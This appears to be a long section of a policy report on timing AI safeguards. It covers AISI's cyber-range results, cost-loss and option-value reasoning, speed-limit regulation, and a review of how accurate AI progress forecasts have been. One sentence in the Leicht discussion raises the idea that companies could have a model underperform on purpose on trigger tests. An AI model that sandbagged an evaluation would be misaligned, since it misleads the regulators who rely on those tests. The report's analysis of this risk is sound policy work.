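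Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78 percent unlikely. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Because both models succeeded in every run the first time AISI tested them on it, the test can't show how far their abilities exceed it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design, titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

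Part of the change from never to always comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on graded tests. Success on attacks against real software and hardware rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, while neither model solved any of the hardest, "Elite" challenges. On a test of complete, multi-stage attacks, success rose from 27 to 59 percent. These are large gains for one step between models, but GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had much of the ability already, so a rule based on the graded tests would have given a warning that one based on Zero Energy couldn't.

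The test conditions also favoured the models. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that AISI had switched the safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Skipping some steps can matter a great deal when every step has to succeed. Even so, the scoring probably doesn't explain everything. Constantin reports that the models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

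Suppose a rule had used The Last Ones as its trigger and Zero Energy as its capability threshold. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. The rule would have given about seven months of warning at most, since GPT-6 Astra may have been capable of Zero Energy earlier. With a nine-month lag, the protection would not have been ready until January 2027.

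## Weighing the cost of acting late against the cost of acting early

An earlier trigger brings protection sooner, but it also more often requires protection before anyone needs it. Rule-makers therefore have to compare the harm from acting too late with the harm from acting too early. People who use weather forecasts make the same comparison when they decide how likely a storm must be before they cancel an event or evacuate a city.

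### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters' standard answer, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy analysed in the 1960s, is the cost-loss rule. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it with someone who will lose L if bad weather comes and can avoid that loss by paying C beforehand. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while protecting costs C whatever the weather does. Protecting is therefore cheaper when:

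p > C/L

L includes only the loss that protection would avoid. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on security that would prevent $200 million of harm if someone tried to steal its model. The ratio of cost to avoidable loss is 10 percent. At a 15 percent chance of theft, doing nothing costs $30 million on average, so the developer should pay for the security. At a 5 percent chance, doing nothing costs $10 million on average, so it should not, even though a theft might still happen.

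The rule needs a probability, and a single prediction is a poor substitute. Palmer and Richardson compared one high-resolution rain forecast for Europe with a set of forecasts whose spread gave a probability. For people with very high or very low cost-loss ratios, the single forecast was no better than knowing how often it usually rains. A policymaker who worries about rare, very costly events has a low ratio, so a prediction that a capability will arrive in 2028 is of little use without an estimate of the chance that it comes sooner.

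The rule also minimises the average loss, which may be the wrong aim when one loss could be ruinous. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 10 percent. To minimise the average loss, forecasters should accept false alarms on about 8 percent of the days without the hazard, but to limit losses in the worst months they should accept them on about 23 percent.

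False alarms can also make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the cost-loss model so that users comply less as false alarms increase, and found that forecasters could then do better by warning only at a probability above C/L. This is less of a problem for a binding security rule than for a storm warning, because companies can't just ignore the rule. But a government that halted AI development over a false alarm might find it hard to order another halt.

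### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

Someone who can act later also has to consider what they might learn in the meantime. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, extended the rule to an organiser who can cancel a Saturday event on Thursday for C₂, or on Friday, with a better forecast, for a higher cost C₁. The organiser should cancel on Thursday if:

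C₂ < p′·C₁ + (1 − p′)·p̂·L

Here p′ is the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel, and p̂ is the chance of bad weather if the forecast isn't that bad.

Suppose a developer can build its protection for $10 million if it starts this quarter or $20 million if it rushes next quarter, and the avoidable loss is $100 million. There is a 30 percent chance that next quarter's tests will raise the probability of harm to 60 percent; otherwise they will lower it to 5 percent. The probability today is therefore 21.5 percent, well above the simple rule's 10 percent threshold for starting. But waiting for the tests and building only if the probability rises costs 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 = $9.5 million on average, slightly less than starting now.

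If the tests would reveal nothing new, the probability next quarter would still be 21.5 percent. That is above the 20 percent at which the rushed work pays for itself, so waiting would cost the full $20 million. Waiting has value only if it brings new evidence, and a saturated test provides almost none.

### Choosing a date

For most AI protections, the decision is when to have them ready. Suppose each month of protection before the crossing date T costs c, and each month without it after T costs h. Forecasters give a probability distribution for T, where F(a) is the chance that the crossing comes by date a.

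Moving the readiness date a one month later saves c if the crossing hasn't happened by then, which has probability 1 − F(a). It costs h if the crossing has happened, which has probability F(a). The best date is where these balance, c·(1 − F(a)) = h·F(a), which gives:

F(a) = c/(c + h)

If acting late costs nine times as much as acting early (h = 9c), protection should be ready when the forecast gives a 10 percent chance that a model has already crossed the threshold. If the two costs are equal, it should be ready at the 50 percent point. This is the cost-loss rule applied to choosing a date instead of making a yes-or-no decision. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes the same approach in weather forecasting, where a user picks the point in the forecast distribution that fits their cost-loss ratio and acts if the forecast value there passes a limit.

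The formula shows a weakness in this report's opening example of a forecast-triggered rule, which fires when forecasters expect a crossing within six months. If "expect" means "think more likely than not" and preparation takes six months, the protection will be ready when there is a 50 percent chance that the crossing has already happened. That timing is right only if a month of lateness is no worse than a month of earliness. If h is nine times c, the rule should fire once the chance of a crossing within six months reaches 10 percent.

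The choice of date also depends on who bears each cost. A developer that bears all of c but only a ninth of the harm would treat the two costs as equal and choose the 50 percent point, however well it forecasts. A regulator that lets the developer choose the date should expect protection to come late for this reason alone.

### When a forecast is cheaper than waiting for a test

A trend-triggered rule with no safety margin makes protection late by the total lag every time, so it costs h·τ. The cost of a forecast-triggered rule depends on how wrong the forecasts are. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and the rule uses the best date, it costs on average:

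(c + h)·σ·φ(z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the forecast to the chosen date, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For the 10 percent point, z is −1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755.

Suppose τ and σ are both six months and h is 9c. The trend-triggered rule costs 9c × 6 = 54c. The forecast-triggered rule has protection ready 7.7 months before the middle of the forecast. Averaged over the possible outcomes, it has eight months of being early and 0.3 months of being late, which cost 10.5c in total. Most of that comes from being early, but the total is still only about a fifth of what the trend-triggered rule costs.

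The two rules cost the same when σ = h·τ/((c + h)·φ(z)). Below that value the forecast-triggered rule is cheaper.

| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Best point in the forecast | Break-even σ if τ = 6 months | Break-even σ if τ = 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 4.7 months | 7.9 months |
| Equal | 50% | 7.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 times | 25% | 14 months | 24 months |
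| 9 times | 10% | 31 months | 51 months |

These results are illustrative, because nobody has measured c or h for a real AI protection and real forecast errors may not follow a bell curve. But the table does show that forecasts can be useful without being very accurate. When lateness costs nine times as much as earliness, a forecast with a standard error of two and a half years still beats a six-month lag.

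The formula also assumes that forecasts are too early as often as they are too late, but recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too late. If forecasts were six months late on average and nobody corrected for it, the forecast-triggered rule in the example would cost 18c instead of 10.5c.

Rule-makers can also use both triggers and act on whichever fires first. If acting early and acting late are equally costly, the two rules break even at a σ of 7.5 months, where each alone costs 6c. Using both costs about 4.7c if the forecast date is set half a standard deviation later than the middle of the forecast, because the test result limits how late protection can start.

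### Very wide forecasts

Forecasts of the most consequential capabilities are much less precise than the table allows for. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord collects forecasts for advanced AI and argues that most people should hold a broad distribution instead of picking an early or a late date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, gave a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own range for AI that transforms the world runs from three years to a hundred.

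Using Kokotajlo's numbers, a developer that protects at the 10 percent point would be ready in 2027. It would have an even chance of paying for protection for at least three years before the crossing, and a one-in-ten chance of paying for more than 23. Its average cost would exceed 54c, so a trend-triggered rule with a six-month lag would be cheaper. This is a reason to prefer observed triggers for distant and vaguely defined capabilities. It is a weaker reason for a specific test that the best models have nearly passed, because the forecast range is far narrower.

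Ord nonetheless rejects waiting, because the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events are close, when only crude responses will be possible. In the model, this is a claim that τ is long. With a lag of two years, the trend-triggered rule would cost 216c instead of 54c. A developer can also revise its decision, which the model doesn't allow for. If the forecast date moves ten years later, the developer can scale the protection back and stop incurring most of its cost.

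### If the harm grows or the crossing never comes

Holding h constant is another simplification, since a more capable model can do more damage. If harm per month doubles every five months, along with capability, a six-month delay causes 9.4h of harm instead of 6h, and a ten-month delay causes 21.6h instead of 10h.

With σ at six months and h starting at 9c, the best date moves from the 10 percent point of the forecast to about the 7 percent point. The forecast-triggered rule then costs 11.5c and the trend-triggered rule 84c. The break-even σ is still about 30 months, but at that level of uncertainty, protection should be ready 78 months before the middle of the forecast instead of 38. In practice, when harm grows fast and the forecast is very uncertain, this means protecting now.

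The possibility that no model ever crosses the threshold has the opposite effect. If q is the chance that a crossing ever happens, the rule is to be ready once q·F(a) reaches c/(c + h), where F(a) now describes the timing of the crossing if it happens. If h is 9c and q is one half, F(a) must reach 20 percent. At that ratio of h to c, the forecast never justifies protecting in advance if q is below 10 percent.

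False alarms also become costly, because the developer keeps incurring costs after the expected date has passed. Suppose σ is six months and the developer gives up two years after the middle of the forecast if nothing has happened. At q = 0.5, the forecast-triggered rule costs about 20c and the trend-triggered rule 27c. At q = 0.4 they cost about the same, and below that, waiting for the test costs less. Much of the disagreement over early action is therefore about q, and better estimates of T won't settle it.

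### The case for waiting

Economists have a general argument for hesitating before spending money that can't be recovered. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Metis AI* (2026) notes that a standard expected-value calculation misses this value because it treats the decision as if people could make it only once. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later turned the idea into a theory of investment, in which committing money gives up the option to wait, so a firm should require more than a small expected profit before it commits.

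Suppose a regulator can impose a security standard that costs companies 100 and suits only one kind of AI system. There is a 50 percent chance that this kind of system will dominate, and the outcome will be clear in a year. If it dominates, the standard will prevent harm worth 260; otherwise, the standard will prevent nothing. Imposing the standard now gains 130 − 100 = 30 on average.

If 40 of the harm would fall in the first year, a regulator that waits gains 0.5 × (260 − 40 − 100) = 60. Acting now is also worthwhile, but it gains half as much. Waiting is equally likely to avoid wasting 100 or to allow the first year's harm, so the regulator should wait only if that harm is below 100.

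*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a delay counts as an option only if the person waiting has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision still to make. A government that waits for proof of a catastrophic capability may have none of these if the harm is unlimited or companies have grown too powerful to regulate. The paper also considers a middle course, in which a firm runs a small trial that costs something but teaches it about its own needs before it commits.

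#### Rules that lock in

The kind of AI system that matters has changed several times while lawmakers were writing rules for it. *A Moving Target*, Leicht's July 2025 essay on AI policy, traces this through the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters first aimed at particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models based on how much computing power went into training them. Developers then began making much of their progress by letting models compute for longer while answering, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't capture. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have become just as outdated, and fears that mistaken rules could become lasting barriers.

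He is also sceptical of if-then laws. If the condition is vague, companies can't tell when the law will apply to them. If it is specific, they can train a model towards the test or have it underperform on purpose. Lawmakers get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. The saturated and ambiguous tests of 2026 support his doubts about measurement.

But Leicht doesn't conclude that governments should wait for visible effects. He points out that a new technique could raise capability so abruptly that policymakers would learn too late that it mattered, and he supports transparency rules in the meantime. His argument is strongest against detailed rules tied to one technique and much weaker against guarding model weights, which a developer needs to do however it trained the model.

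#### Benefits that come later

Delay also harms the people whom better AI would have helped. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk x of killing everyone was below about 97 percent, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 falls to 40.

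That result depends on counting only people who are alive today. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best if future generations count too and the delays reduce the risk of extinction. Even when only existing people count, the best policy in his model is often to wait while safety improves, usually for less than ten years. He suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His figures are therefore a much stronger argument against an indefinite halt than against a trigger that delays a release by a few months.

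*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the losses from a limited slowdown in AI development. In the model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on data. To slow down, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path some months behind schedule. Because its computing power keeps growing, it can follow that path with a smaller share and use the rest for safety.

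If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the least costly version of this plan takes 7.5 months of safety work and reduces the value customers receive over five years by 4.1 percent. If safety research is much less productive, a more cautious version reduces that value by 13 percent and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan doesn't convert risk into money, so these figures can't be used to set c and h, but they suggest that a slowdown of several months might cost much less than permanently losing AI's benefits.

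#### What counts as an early cost

The cost of acting early depends heavily on which policy the trigger sets off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that early spending on evaluation and technical staff would remain useful even if advanced AI takes until 2050. It also describes costs of premature regulation that are easy to overlook, such as rules that favour large companies over start-ups or discourage research that nobody then hears about.

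They warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to an extreme enough disaster. The date formula has the same weakness. If h is 99 times c, protection should be ready at the 1 percent point, and if h has no limit, protection is always overdue. Forecasters have the least evidence about such extreme points, so a rule that depends on them is only as good as a guess. A large h is a safer justification for cheap measures than for a halt.

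### Delay can be irreversible too

The option-value argument counts only one kind of irreversible step, the money spent on protection. Arrow and Fisher wrote about the opposite case, in which developing a wild area destroys it permanently and the option worth keeping is to leave it alone. Nobody can take back a model's weights once a company has released them or thieves have copied them, so holding a model back for a month keeps open the choice of whether to release it. The same theory can therefore support delaying the technology as well as delaying a regulation.

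Climate economists weigh these two irreversibilities against each other. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a 2026 textbook, has an exercise in which a planner can cut emissions now or first learn how sensitive the climate is. In the textbook's treatment, waiting is better when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and acting early is better when learning is slow and a dangerous tipping point could come soon. AI in 2026 looks more like the second case in cyberattacks, where capability has moved faster than the tests. Slower effects of AI, such as changes in employment, may be more like the first.

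In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control, and the regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of it below a ceiling. Pausing after the company has exceeded the ceiling can't undo the breach. A later pause has an advantage, since better models may make safety research more productive, but the ceiling limits how long the company can wait.

Gans (2024) argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. The argument is stronger when people can reverse adoption. It is a good reason not to hold back an ordinary product that its maker can withdraw, but it doesn't work for a harm that would be catastrophic the first time it appeared.

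### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines these considerations in one model. A company scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. People learn which it is partly from the scaling and partly from the passage of time. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if the technology is good or suffer less if it is bad.

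The regulator sets a speed limit in three steps:

1. It works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it controlled it directly, using only what it knows itself.
2. It caps the company at that level for each period and charges nothing below the cap.
3. It adjusts the planned path as it learns more, allowing faster growth after good news and slower growth after bad.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by steering the technology itself, because the company may know nothing extra. If the company does know more, it may choose to stay below the cap, perhaps because it has seen a warning sign. The company is at least as willing to take risks as society, so a level it finds too risky is also too risky for society. Its choice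 to go slower therefore never leaves society worse off on average.

Their second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, a speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace later. This is useful given that companies have changed their own thresholds as models approached them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, had earlier reached a similar result for a quantity limit that changes as evidence comes in.

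A speed limit slows growth during the lag instead of trying to predict it. If a limit held capability to one doubling every ten months, the best AI model's capability would double during the lag in the worked example instead of quadrupling. Slowing down also preserves the option to stop, and Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to let people use the extra time to make a harmful technology safe.

The guarantee protects against not knowing what the company knows or wants, but the regulator still needs a sound estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. The regulator also needs to observe the technology's level, and an outdated measurement of an AI model that the company uses only internally could put the cap in the wrong place. The theoretical model has one company and no foreign rivals, so it leaves out competition, a main objection to slowing down.

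Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where a limit should be or who should set it. In June 2026, six months before AISI published its Zero Energy results, they thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments had been premature, and that the world was perhaps still "some distance from warranting any policy action".

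## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Judging how far away a dangerous capability is, as Koh and Sanguanmoo did, requires a forecast. People have checked many forecasts of AI progress against events. Most of the recent ones predicted that new capabilities would arrive later than they did, though some well-known older ones predicted them far too early.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

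In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared what several groups had expected with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

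Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025, as a member of a panel that regularly predicts AI progress, he estimated that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models scored 53 percent by the end of 2025.

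Most of the panel expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time on METR's measure by the end of 2026. Models reached that level in April. Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year seems on track.

Revenue grew faster than expected too. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the largest AI company has $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic had about $65 billion that month. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out too optimistic, since his median for the frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment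 by now.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

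Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between that trend and the older one. He also misjudged low benchmark scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can climb much faster than expected. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

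Anyone who doubted the faster trend in early 2025 would have underestimated progress on nearly every question for the same reason, so these misses are weaker evidence than independent ones would be. They are good evidence that forecasters reacted late to one change of pace, but weaker evidence that today's forecasts also underestimate progress.

### Tournaments and surveys

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute has scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

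| What happened | Chance that experts gave it | Chance that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about every technology. Their median forecasts were that machines would capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

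Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The program did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, it takes almost no resources to run, and a forecaster whose predictions trigger a rule should be able to beat it.

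A younger and less eminent group made better forecasts about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual best score was 40.7 percent. Most of Todd's panel, who answered later, expected the best score at the end of 2026 to be lower than 40.7 percent.

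On other tests, the survey's median forecast was 20 points too low for hacking, 13 points too low for using a computer and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion.

Some questions were about real policy triggers. Respondents gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts much help with such weapons. They gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks and a 65 percent chance of a higher rating for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

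A single survey can't show whether people change their minds for good reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined, asks the same people repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the institute repeated a question from the panel's opening round, held in summer 2025. Repeated questions may help separate real learning from noise and identify who updates best, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

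### Predictions that came too early

Some of the best-known predictions overestimated progress. In his 2016 essay *The Third Transportation Revolution*, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September. The one that came true was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate doesn't apply to forecasters in general.

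Counting right and wrong forecasts also doesn't show how far off each one was. Of the 69 forecasts in the annual State of AI Report from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. For a policy trigger, a prediction that comes true three months late is very different from one that still hasn't come true ten years later.

Forecasters have long tended to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, will arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Surveys of AI researchers gave a median date of 2061 in a paper published in 2018 and 2047 in 2023. The 2023 median was 24 years away, so the change may reflect real progress or a return to the old habit.

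Bolder forecasts of AGI cannot yet be fully judged. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's predictions. It rates three as on track, four as undecided and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Dates that move

The AI Futures Project has documented in unusual detail how its forecasts have changed. The table gives the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. For April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that both medians shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

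| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Earlier changes were larger. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

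Some of the changes came from AI progress and others from the forecasters' methods. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly after correcting errors in the group's model. In April 2026 both men shortened their estimate of METR's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length AI would need to handle to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

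A rule requiring preparations whenever Kokotajlo's median was less than three years away would have applied in January 2025 and lapsed by April. The same rule based on Lifland's median would not have applied at all in 2025.

In early 2026, several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its prediction, but they were comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so a forecast-triggered rule has to specify which statistic it uses.

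The group also raised its estimate of how fast events were moving relative to its 2025 scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario.

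All the forecasters behind that update now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of the first milestone before 2029. The largest reason for the change was METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Several simple extrapolations gave similar dates, between July 2027 and mid-2028, but because the forecasts moved this far on evidence from one company, they could move back if METR's estimate turns out to be too high.

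### Forecasts of faster AI research

Forecasting how much AI will speed up AI research is difficult partly because people disagree about how much it does so now. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If the uplift is u, the gain over unaided work is u − 1. The model assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals until u reaches about 20, when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The time left is:

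(doubling time of the gain) × log₂(19/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, the gain takes 21 months, or 4.25 doublings, to rise from 1 to the required 19, which gives May 2028.

A METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards, put today's uplift at 1.04 to 1.2. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may have overestimated, the average was 4. The same formula gives May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and September 2027 with a starting value of 4, so the choice of starting value alone moves the forecast by 20 months.

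Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, privately estimated the uplift at 1.7 for all the labour in AI research. Research would speed up by less than that, because it also needs computing power, which faster staff don't supply.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that models would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time in about four years, and that AI research might speed up substantially from around then. It assumed that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 170 days, which gives about 8.6 doublings in four years. At the two faster doubling times METR gave in January 2026, 131 and 89 days, the same growth would take 3.1 or 2.1 years. The author had little confidence in extrapolating over four years and thought faster growth plausible.

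By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had inferred from METR's report that AI was already speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by then, and his was the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts. A rule triggered by a forecast probability of 5 percent would not have taken effect.

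### Setting a trigger with these forecasts

Rule-makers need to know forecast errors in months to set a trigger, so the table converts errors to months where the forecasts allow it. The conversion for the 2025 revenue forecast assumes steady growth from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted date | Forecast too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on FrontierMath | Survey of 421 people | End of 2025 | About 0 months |
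| $16 billion in revenue for three companies | Survey of 421 people | End of 2025 | About 5 months |
| $90 billion in revenue for two companies | Superforecasters | End of 2026 | At least 5 months |
| Three-hour tasks at 80% reliability | Most of Todd's panel | End of 2026 | About 8 months |
| 32% on FrontierMath | Todd | End of 2026 | At least 12 months |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | End of 2026 | At least 12 months |

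These errors average seven months, with a standard deviation of about five. Including the SWE-bench forecast, which was too high, would lower the average and widen the spread. Forecasts of a specific measure a year or so ahead are therefore plausibly six months late on average, with a standard deviation, σ, of about six months. If acting late does nine times as much harm as acting early, a rule triggered by such a forecast would still do only about a third as much harm as a trend-triggered rule with a six-month lag.

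Forecasts of broader milestones are much less certain. In August, the three authors of the AI Futures Project's update gave these dates for AI that a company would rather keep than its programmers:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

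If the early half of each forecast followed a bell curve, its standard deviation (σ) would be about 8 months for Kokotajlo's forecast and 19 and 24 months for the other two. The late halves of Halstead's and Lifland's forecasts are far wider than the early halves. If acting early and acting late are equally harmful, a policy triggered by a forecast with a σ of 7.5 months does as well as one triggered by a trend with a six-month detection lag. Only Kokotajlo's forecast comes near that σ.

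Rules based on a median forecast would often have triggered too late. Suppose a developer needs six months to build a protection against models that can complete three-hour tasks, and starts when the panel's median forecast for such models is six months away. The developer would have started in July 2026 and finished at the end of the year, eight months after models reached that level. Under a trend-triggered rule, the protection would have been ready sooner if testers had needed less than two months to detect that models had reached it.

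A rule with a lower probability threshold triggers sooner, but how much sooner depends on whose forecasts it uses. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that triggered at 50 percent would have missed all four AI results. At 10 percent, it would have caught three of them with the experts' forecasts but only one with the superforecasters'. At 5 percent, it would have caught all four with the experts' forecasts and three with the superforecasters'. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. If forecasters' probabilities are accurate, a capability to which they give a 10 percent chance fails to arrive in the stated period nine times out of ten.

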